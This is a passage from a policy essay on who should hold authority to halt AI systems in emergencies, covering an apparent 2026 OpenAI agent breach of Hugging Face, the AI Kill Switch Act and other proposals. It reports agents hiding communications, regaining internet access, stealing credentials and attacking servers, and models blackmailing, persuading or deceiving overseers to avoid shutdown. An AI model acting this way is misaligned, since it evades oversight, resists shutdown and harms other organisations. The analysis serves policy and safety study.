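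OpenAI kept widening its response for more than a week after July 20. By July 23 it had shut down all known work involving the family of research models that led the attack. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, but on July 29 its staff found and shut down one more version they had missed. Even an executive with authority to shut everything down on July 20 would have needed a complete list of what was running.

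### Who reviewed the July decisions

OpenAI investigated its own response with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. The resulting report is unusually detailed and includes facts that embarrass the company, such as the advice on June 27 not to stop the test.

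The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why, using about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside their scope. They therefore had no mandate to examine the five and a half hours OpenAI took to begin stopping the tests on July 19.

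Wijk and colleagues describe other limits. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They also say they worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

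The reviewers had better evidence than most reviewers of an emergency, because they could read much of the agents' reasoning as it happened. The human decisions have not yet been independently examined in that way. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to interview staff, rerun the models involved and search their training data. Interviews would matter most for judging a halt decision, because investigators can learn from a log when an engineer received an alert, but not why the engineer thought it was harmless.

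### Would a named decision-maker have prevented the breach?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Naming someone to give halt orders would mainly help with the second failure.

In late May, an OpenAI team knew about the message board and the internet access, but nobody told the leaders who would later need to know. A named decision-maker could have given the team an obvious person to tell. Late May might have been the most valuable time to intervene, because OpenAI later found that training had been rewarding the agents for probing their surroundings and sharing information in forbidden ways. But intervening would still have required someone on the team to see the discovery as a safety problem and the decision-maker to agree.

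On June 27 the alert reached the right people, and they correctly connected it to the test. OpenAI doesn't say who had the final word on whether to continue, and its plan to "clarify decision rights" suggests that the staff may not have been sure. They still concluded that the test could continue, and a designated decision-maker with the same information might well have agreed. A written trigger, such as a rule that any forbidden communication between agents stops a test, would have been more likely to change the outcome than designating a decision-maker.

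Even a halt on June 27 might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from tests launched on or after July 7. OpenAI had paused several evaluations just before then, while it repaired the damaged service. Its staff fixed the weakness they had found and wiped the message board without understanding what the agents had been using it for. The tests resumed, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and set up a new board.

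The Salem reactor likewise went back into service before anyone noticed that its automatic trip had failed. The restart is therefore the strongest case for a named decision-maker at OpenAI. If one person had been required to read every earlier warning before approving it, that person would have had a good chance of connecting the events of late May, June 27 and July 5. The offshore drilling rules also leave restarts to one person.

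From July 8 until the attack ended, the bottleneck was detection, because without an alert a decision-maker would have had nothing to act on. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many of its models but had not applied those monitors to this test. The company estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate by running the monitors on a known incident after improving them with hindsight, so they might do less well against something new.

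The timing would also have tested any plan that depended on one person. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, as did much of the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning pages someone within minutes on any day. A company that named a single executive would need a deputy with the same authority for nights, weekends and holidays.

Faster action could have limited the July 19 attack, in which agents targeted OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. They later gained administrator control of a group of research computers. Under the new 30-minute rule, staff might have stopped the tests by about 12:35. But the first alert showed only odd account activity, and staff needed time to trace it to ExploitGym, so even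 someone with full authority might not have known what to switch off. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt every evaluation of a given type at once, which would let responders act before they know which test is responsible.

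## Proposals to assign emergency authority over AI in advance

OpenAI's 30-minute rule and its planned tool for halting evaluations apply only inside OpenAI. Between July and November 2026, American lawmakers and officials proposed letting the government order a halt at any large developer. The most detailed proposal, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers four of the five terms of a grant of authority but not expiry.

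### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026. Their announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), gives two reasons for it: OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. The sponsors want developers to keep a working way to stop their models, and they want the government to have a clear process for ordering developers to use it.

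The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give emergency authority over AI to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. The bill sets no time limit on the consultation and makes no exception for an official who can't be reached. It also names no deputy, so the department's succession rules would determine who acts if the secretary is unavailable.

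A company would come under the bill if it meets three tests:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices, or a product that contains one.
- It offers that system to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. The yearly updates would help the law keep up with the technology and would also let the secretary change which companies must obey the secretary's orders.

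The revenue test would probably exclude the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example, which ran an adapted hacking model in a rented part of a data centre. The secretary could give orders to the data centre's operator only if the operator met all three tests. The bill would therefore mostly help with the second and third steps on Colgan and colleagues' ladder, where a large developer cuts off access to its own model or shuts it down.

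The secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Something sabotages or obstructs a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down.
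- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is looser than any published definition of loss of control discussed earlier. Its examples are serious, such as a system that gains access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) without permission. But an AI office assistant that deleted a customer's files to finish a task sooner might also meet the definition. The secretary could therefore usually find an incident that qualifies, though the response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a major model over a few lost files.

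The trigger is also too narrow, because the incident must already have happened. A fire officer can clear a building if they reasonably believe people are in danger. Under the bill, if researchers found that a popular model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the secretary could not act until the model had done something on the list. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, described it as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only in the part about what companies must be able to do, not in the part about emergency orders.

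Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary could order any of these measures. Since the text introduces them with "may include", the secretary could perhaps order others, such as a pause in training.

The bill also lists milder measures, including slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu's office says the act would establish this graduated framework, but the bill would only require the secretary to consider making companies have one. The secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules for companies, which might be years before anyone gives an order.

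After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. These duties are among the best parts of the bill because they protect the evidence a later reviewer would need and require someone outside the company to find out whether the halt worked.

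A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for breaking the other requirements. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, or $20 million a day, might lose more by obeying a full shutdown than by paying the fine. The department would also have to hold a hearing before it could impose a fine. The attorney general could ask a federal court to force the company to comply, but the government would then have to wait for a judge, as it would today.

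Another clause could weaken the duty to have an off switch. The bill does not count a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose off switch failed in an emergency, as long as it repaired the switch in that time, though the drafters may have had late forms and missing signatures in mind.

### How an order would end, and who could challenge it

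An order under the bill would last until the secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside, and the secretary would not have to review it once the company had fixed the problem. The bill also sets no test for when a model may restart. Thad Allen gave permission to keep the Deepwater Horizon well closed one day at a time, which forced him to keep reconsidering the decision. A shutdown order that lapsed after a week unless the secretary renewed it and gave reasons would have a similar effect.

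The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. This could correct an obvious mistake, such as an order that names the wrong model, but it is a poor form of review because the secretary would be judging a complaint about their own order.

Courts could review orders too. The company would have 60 days from the order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., but the court would have no deadline for ruling. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an order while they consider a case, and the bill does not prevent this, so a judge could in principle intervene quickly. But a judge may hesitate to let a company restart a model that the government has just called dangerous.

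Only the company could use these procedures. A hospital that relied on the model would be entitled to a warning where practicable, but the bill gives it no way to argue that the halt is endangering patients. The secretary would also have to report to Congress on the incident, the reasons for the order and the actions taken, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

The bill has made little visible progress. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, lists it as in committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it lapses and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

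### Would the bill have covered the incidents its sponsors cite?

A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense because developers would have a reason to run fewer tests if it counted as an emergency every time a test got a model to lie or resist being shut down.

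But the July breach began in a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The company's lawyers could argue that everything the agents did, including the attack on Hugging Face, was part of structured testing.

The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could reasonably answer that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left that environment and reached another company's servers. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. A court could rule either way, and an official who needed to act within hours would not want to depend on the ruling. A narrower exclusion would be easy to write. It could, for example, stop applying as soon as a system affects people or computers outside the test.

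The drafters may not have known about the breach. The text that Lieu's office posted is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's first public statement, so the sponsors seem to have presented an existing draft as the answer to the breach.

It is also unclear whether an order could extend to the model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had built that model only for internal use. The bill would cover OpenAI because of the models it sells, but the bill's tests all refer to a technology that the company offers to others and earns money from.

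The bill's reporting deadline would also have come too late for the warning to be useful. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4. By then it had already shut down the last version of the model that its staff had missed. The secretary might have heard sooner from Hugging Face or the press.

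The June case fits no better. The Commerce Department reportedly acted because of a jailbreak. Nobody had died, and there was no public sign that the model had hidden anything or resisted a shutdown. The secretary would have had to argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. That stretches the definition, because the goal is the user's.

If an order had been possible, it could have been better than the export order, which excluded people by nationality. The secretary could have told Anthropic to suspend the accounts or patterns of use that posed a risk. Anthropic could have asked for reconsideration by June 14 and had an answer by about June 19, and it could also have gone to court. The export controls lasted until June 30, and Anthropic had few grounds to challenge them in court.

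The bill would leave those export controls in place, so officials could still use them if they could not show that a covered incident had occurred or did not want to defend an order before a judge. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali's study of unlawful emergencies found that governments broke the rules more often where a second chamber had to approve a declaration, which gives some reason to worry that officials would avoid the new law's limits. If Congress wants officials to accept those limits, it probably also has to restrict the use of export controls for the same purpose.

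### California's order and recommendations

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on September 18, 2026. It told the state's Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and to report within two months on possible changes to state law. The order itself gave nobody the power to stop a model. One of the possible changes was a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation checking regularly that it works. Another was a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report, so that it would cover the recent cases of AI agents hacking other companies, a kind of event that H.R. 9917 may leave out.

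The state published the results on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop ways to contain and shut down their models, with outside verification, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap how much AI systems are used to design their own successors. This cap would be a lasting limit on research rather than an emergency order. Officials might still be tempted to use one power when they lacked grounds for the other.

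According to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to act against a system that has gone wrong. The company would therefore decide first, with the state as a backstop. This has clear advantages, since the company's engineers know the system and can usually stop it with less disruption.

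It also raises the question of what counts as a refusal. A chief executive who says no has refused, but it is harder to say whether a company has refused if its engineers are still investigating after six hours, or if it suspends some accounts when officials want the whole model shut down. The law could settle this with a deadline, for instance by treating a company as having refused if it has neither contained the system nor shown that the warning is false within two hours of an official's request.

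In July, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, and it began stopping them on the day it found out. A power that officials could use only if a company refused to stop its agents would therefore have been useless for most of that incident. The proposed reporting rules would have helped more, because they would cut the time for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Counting from July 20, the state would have had a report by July 22. OpenAI did not stop all use of the main model until July 25, so officials could still have pressed it to act faster.

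Newsom's announcement gives the shutdown power to "the state", without naming an official. The Office of Emergency Services is an obvious candidate because it already receives incident reports under SB 53 and manages other disasters. The governor is another, and would have more authority in a dispute with a large company but also more reason to think about donors, headlines and the next election. The choice could also affect people outside California, because a company that the state orders to shut down a model may do so for users around the world.

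Independent auditors would test companies' models throughout training, development and deployment, and verify their shutdown procedures. Under the recommendations, the state would license these auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Assigned auditors could more easily report that a shutdown procedure does not work, but someone else would still have to judge whether an official was right to use it.

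Starting December 7, legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

A proposed California ballot measure would give emergency authority to a state AI safety commission with seven appointed members, according to the California Attorney General's official summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). The commission could issue emergency orders to deal with "imminent catastrophic harm", according to the Attorney General's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report*. It could also fine companies up to 20 percent of their California revenue for some violations, whereas the fines in H.R. 9917 are fixed amounts. Such a commission would need a rule for emergencies, such as letting one member issue an order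 that lapses unless a majority confirms it within a day. Otherwise, an official would have to reach at least four people before the commission could act.

### The SAFE AI Act and other federal plans

On November 19, a day after California's announcement, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another federal bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors have not introduced the bill, and Beyer says they are still asking experts for advice on its text.

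This trigger concerns danger rather than past events, so an official could act before anyone was hurt, but it also relies much more on that official's judgement. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, objects that neither "serious and immediate danger" nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence would be enough. It advises companies to write down observable signs, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and to name a decision-maker and a deputy for each level of severity.

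That advice would suit legislators too. They could combine a general standard with a short list of events that automatically meet it, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. The official could then act at once on a listed event, but would have to explain the danger in writing for any other event.

The table compares the three main American proposals. The California entries come from the governor's announcement and the CalMatters article, and the SAFE AI Act entries come from the sponsors' announcement.

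| Term | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | "The state" | No official named |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An emergency in which a company refuses to act | A model poses a serious and immediate danger |
| Scope | Proportionate action by a large developer, up to a full shutdown | Immediate shutdown | Stopping dangerous models |
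| Expiry | None | None given | None given |
| Review | Reconsideration by the secretary, then a federal appeals court | None given for orders; independent auditors check models and shutdown procedures | A promise of "due process" |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced, in committee | No bill yet | Outline published, bill not introduced |

Other plans would put different people in charge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic has proposed a bill that would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, and would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. The death threshold is five times the one in H.R. 9917, and the damage threshold is ten times as high. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators were working on a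 draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

Congress may therefore have to choose between the Commerce Department, which has already used its export powers on a frontier model, and the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the federal cybersecurity agency. The president put the director of national intelligence in charge of his new task force on AI, but under H.R. 9917 the director would only be consulted.

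Congress also has to decide what happens to state orders. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", which would let California keep its own shutdown power, while the Senate draft might remove that power. H.R. 9917 does not mention state orders. If a federal and a state official can each order a halt, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, they would miss fewer emergencies but order more needless halts. The company could restart its model only after both had withdrawn their orders, so the more cautious official would decide when the halt ends. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but it would be much worse for a model that the federal government was using to defend its own networks. A law that allows both orders should therefore specify which one prevails.

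### A minister's power in the United Kingdom

An amendment proposed to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a government minister order a shutdown and let companies challenge the order in the High Court. Like H.R. 9917, it gives the decision to one senior politician and has judges review it afterwards.

The High Court keeps a judge on call at night and on weekends for urgent applications, so a company might get a hearing within hours. The judge would face the difficulty that Posner and Vermeule describe, because most of the technical evidence would come from the minister's advisers and the company, and there would be little time to test either account. A short suspension would be easier to assess than an indefinite one, because the judge could leave it in place until independent experts had examined the system.

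A minister is also accountable to Parliament in a way that an agency's technical staff are not. But ministers change jobs often and may know little about AI when an emergency begins. The minister would need advisers who had practised making the decision, and a deputy who could make it if the minister could not be reached.

### Research proposals

Researchers have mostly worked on how to detect and contain an incident, tasks that the legislative proposals tend to leave to companies. Somani and colleagues' 2025 report for RAND covers detecting a loss of control, passing on the warning and containing the system. They complain that the industry has no clear threshold for an emergency response, a gap that affects whether warnings are passed on. Under a common threshold, the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in late May would have known that it had to report what it saw. A government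 that adopted such a threshold would still have to specify who receives the report and what that person may order.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that runs from deviations, through "bounded" loss of control, to "strict" loss of control, based on the outcome's severity and duration. This could be a more useful trigger for emergency powers than a single definition, because legislators could attach a different power to each level. For instance, an engineer might be able to suspend an agent over a deviation, while only a senior official could order a national shutdown.

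Apollo also recommends limiting where companies use a system, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it may do. Companies can set these limits now, without solving the harder problem of knowing what a model intends. If an agent never had access to the internet or to valuable passwords, a decision-maker has fewer risks to manage and more time. The report's policy measures also include threat modelling and emergency response plans. Whoever deploys the system sets most of the limits, so a company in a hurry could loosen them one customer at a time. A response plan therefore needs to specify who can tighten them again during an incident, and whether that person can overrule the managers who loosened them.

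In May 2026, Gruetzemacher proposed automatic cut-offs for accidents and human-authorised escalation against adversarial systems. With automatic cut-offs, a minister doesn't have to approve a shutdown that must happen within seconds. Requiring human authorisation for escalation keeps a machine from carrying out a drastic step that an adversary might have provoked on purpose.

The July breach shows how hard it can be to tell an accident from an adversary. The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on a test, but agents set up a second message board soon after OpenAI's staff wiped the first. An engineer who saw only the first board might have called it an accident and relied on a simple disconnection, though the second would have been good reason to treat the agents as adversaries.

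Responders could avoid some of this difficulty by letting the cut-off act first in either case, then having a person decide whether the system is resisting and whether to escalate. Because that judgement determines whether anyone may use the stronger powers, legislators who adopted the scheme would have to specify who makes it and whether the same person can authorise the later steps. Rossiter would have objected to one person doing both, since one of his conditions was that the people who will hold emergency power must not decide that an emergency has begun.

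## The argument for a single pre-assigned decision-maker, premise by premise

Rossiter wanted one person to declare an emergency and another to act in it. People who favour a single decision-maker for AI incidents would let one person do both, at least for the first few hours. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some AI incidents do serious harm before a group can agree on what to do.
2. One person can decide sooner without making many more mistakes.
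3. That person would have the information and the means to act.
4. Limits can keep the person from misusing the authority.
5. No other arrangement would work better.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. An executive's decision within minutes doesn't help if the agent is running where the company can't reach it, and an official with the power to stop any model in the country is dangerous if nobody can check that power.

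### Deciding inside a company and compelling a company

The argument could justify a company naming an executive who may halt its own systems, or a legislature naming an official who may order companies to halt theirs. People often discuss these two appointments as if they were the same, but they are quite different.

| | Executive inside the company | Official who can compel a company |
|---|---|---|
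| Source of the authority | A board resolution or written policy | A statute |
| Who must obey | The company's staff | The company |
| Main advantage | Knows the systems and can have staff act within minutes | Can act when the company refuses |
| Most likely error | Halting too late, because a halt costs the company money | Halting too late for lack of information, or halting for political reasons |
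| Out of reach | Copies on other people's computers | Most operators abroad |

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals mainly with the official who would order a shutdown. The U.S. House text would require a company to keep a way of shutting down its models and to report incidents, but would not require it to decide who may use the shutdown mechanism or to use it before an order arrives.

The premises need stronger evidence when the decision-maker is a government official than when they are a company executive. A board could appoint an executive this week and replace them next month if the arrangement went badly. Congress would find a mistake much harder to correct, and it would be granting power over other people's companies.

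### Whether incidents outrun collective decisions

The Hugging Face breach is the best support for this premise. OpenAI's agents got from one server to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A board could probably meet in that time, but a regulator that had to assemble a record and go to court probably could not finish doing both.

But naming one person helps only if an incident is slow enough for one person to decide and too fast for a group. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. By contrast, the hacking agent in Colgan and colleagues' example spreads for several weeks, long enough for a committee that knew about it to meet many times. Nobody has measured how many AI incidents fall between these extremes.

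Even the July breach is weaker evidence than it first appears, because OpenAI's staff spent the hours after the July 19 alert tracing the activity to its source, and the company's account does not mention them waiting for a committee to agree.

Supporters can fairly reply that, even in the fastest incidents, an automatic cut-off only begins the response. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from "threat neutralization", which removes the danger. If responders lift containment too early, the threat could return, because a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other devices. Someone therefore has to decide, over the following hours, whether to widen the containment and when to end it. The premise still holds, but for fewer decisions than its supporters might like.

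### Whether one person would make many more mistakes

In the earlier worked example, one person acting alone did about as well as a slower majority, and adding a group review did better than either. The example assumed that people made honest mistakes, but a system trying to keep running might cause mistakes deliberately.

The AI system could falsify the logs that the decision-maker reads, as in Colgan and colleagues' example, or slant the analysis if responders ask an AI model to help them investigate. It could also send the decision-maker arguments, offers or threats. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that people have already caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch.

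*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test in which 16 models had access to a fictional company's email. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. This figure doesn't measure how often models would do this in real use, because the researchers deliberately left them few other ways to avoid the shutdown and knew of no real case. But the models easily worked out whom to threaten, because the emails identified the one person who was about to act.

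*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) offers some evidence on persuasion. Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate policy questions online with another person or with GPT-4. When the model had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the debates where one side did better. Changing a stranger's mind about school uniforms is much easier than talking a trained engineer out of a shutdown, but GPT-4 was far weaker than today's models.

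Effective technical defences could give a hostile AI system more reason to target the decision-maker who can order the halt. Gruetzemacher describes research at RAND on defences that would force even a superintelligent agent to rely on methods likely to fail or attract attention, such as persuading people.

Whether one person is easier to manipulate than a group depends on the group's voting rule. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of talking any given person out of a justified halt, and succeeds or fails with each person independently.

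| Who must support the halt | Chance that the system prevents it |
|---|---|
| One named person | 20% |
| All five members of a group | 67% |
| Three of the five | 6% |
| Any one of the five | 0.03% |

If every member of a committee can veto a halt, an AI system trying to avoid one needs to persuade only the member who is easiest to persuade. A single decision-maker is safer than that committee, and a majority vote is safer still. But if the system wants a halt, for instance of another model that is monitoring it, the veto committee is safer than a single decision-maker because the system must persuade every member. If any one of five people can order the halt instead, the system has a 67 percent chance of getting it. None of these groups offers much protection if all five people believe the same false log.

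A company can make its decision-maker harder to manipulate. OpenAI's 30-minute rule helps because the default is to pause, so a system gains nothing by stalling or by making somebody unreachable. The company could also forbid the decision-maker to communicate with the suspect system, and pass the decision to a deputy if that person receives a threat.

With such rules, one person could plausibly order a temporary halt without making many more errors than a group. This is less plausible for a decision to restart a system or leave it running, because a hostile system would try hardest to bring about that decision. A company can usually wait for a second opinion before a restart.

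### Information, and a switch that works

For most of the July attack, a decision-maker named in advance would not have known what OpenAI's agents were doing. Even when someone notices a problem, the decision-maker's order still has to reach whoever controls the system, and the system may have copies in places the company doesn't know about.

Supporters can answer that a person who expects to give the order has a reason to fix these problems beforehand. An executive who would take the blame for a failed shutdown will want a complete list of running models and some practice at stopping them. This is sensible, but the incentive doesn't guarantee preparation. The police chief in Uvalde had helped write the plan that put him in command, and he still went into the school without his radios. A board could test the executive's preparation by picking a running agent at random every few months and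 timing how long the executive takes to have it stopped.

Some critics of H.R. 9917 object that the switch would be dangerous. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls the switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will find. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access.

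In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could forge the data that gave the government access to their encrypted messages, so they could keep encrypting while locking the government out. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the CyberScoop piece wrongly says the flaw let unauthorised people exploit the government's access. The flaw is still a useful warning for AI, because it shows that the party under control may disable the mechanism.

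The bill's demand is also fairly ordinary for a model that runs on its developer's own servers. The developer can already turn such a model off, as Anthropic did in June, and the bill would not give the government remote control of it. The objection is more serious for agents that help run banks, power grids and water systems, because an attacker who stole the means to stop them all at once could cause a disaster without corrupting any of them.

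Bambauer and Nguyen make a similar argument in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They want lawmakers to focus instead on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. The CyberScoop piece recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. These measures could prevent many incidents, and some would limit the damage from a halt. But they don't settle what to do about an agent that has already escaped, so Congress has little reason to treat them as a substitute.

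Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, objects to the "sweeping power" the bill would give the Department of Homeland Security and expects serious harm to competition and security. The bill's revenue threshold would spare small companies the direct expense, but they might still suffer if customers become wary of American AI in general.

The sponsors reply that they are not trying to hold the technology back. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said in a statement reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). They can also point to the bill's milder measures, though the bill would not require companies to have them.

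### Systems and operators abroad

An American official's order may have no effect on an agent running on a server in another country. H.R. 9917 would let the secretary investigate abroad where the law allows, and its definition of a covered company does not exclude foreign ones. But the threat of a fine gives a company little reason to comply if it has no business or property in the United States.

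The June order had worldwide effects because an American company ran the models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Such an order can have this reach only while the most dangerous systems are American and stay on their developers' servers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that US export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

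Using the leverage also encourages other countries to escape it. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, reports that the order angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may have reflected a real security concern or been a disproportionate response, and he disagrees with Europeans who saw it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. In either case, a foreign hospital that lost access would have reason to look for another supplier.

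No national appointment can solve this problem, but governments could at least decide whom to call. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, requires each member country to keep a contact point available day and night to help preserve evidence and trace suspects. A similar network for AI incidents would let an official in one country ask a counterpart in another to act within hours. China and Russia have not joined the convention, and they might well stay out of an AI network too.

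### Whether limits can hold

Americans had a version of this argument in 2010, after Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill in June to let the president declare a cyber emergency and order operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures. Critics called the bill an "internet kill switch". Lieberman strengthened their case when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed to be able to do the same.

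The sponsors replied that the president already had a broader power. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a threat of war. The sponsors' bill called for the least disruptive measures feasible, which would have lapsed after 30 days unless the president renewed them. A Senate committee added that the measures could not last more than 120 days without Congress's approval.

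These limits did not reassure people who distrusted whoever might hold the power. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access during mass protests, and the comparison made the American proposal look worse. The senators condemned the shutdown and in February introduced a new version stating that no federal official could shut down the internet. Congress passed neither version.

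H.R. 9917 is narrower in one important way, because each order would apply to a particular company after a particular incident. But unlike the 2010 bill, it has no expiry date. Its sponsors have also adopted the phrase "kill switch", which the senators spent months trying to distance themselves from. Lieu and Moran argue, much as Lieberman and his colleagues did, that a power designed for the purpose is better than an old one that officials have to stretch.

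Political misuse is less hypothetical now than it was in 2010. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A critic quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* objected that the government reserves that label for companies like Huawei that are controlled by foreign adversaries. In the critic's view, the message to investors was "do business on our terms, or we will end your business".

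A few months later, the same administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the legal authority as plausible but the facts as unclear. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes growing concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene.

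None of this proves that officials were punishing Anthropic in June, and the reported jailbreak would have given them an honest reason to act. But outsiders, including other companies deciding how openly to disagree with the government, could not tell whether the action was punishment. A rule that requires officials to write down their evidence at the time and show it to a judge within days therefore also benefits officials who act for good reasons.

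A list of milder steps would help too. On June 26, two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic give a limited group of vetted users access to Mythos 5. If officials had prepared a list of such users beforehand, they could have exempted them from the start, which might have avoided some of the harm that CEPA says the order did to network defenders.

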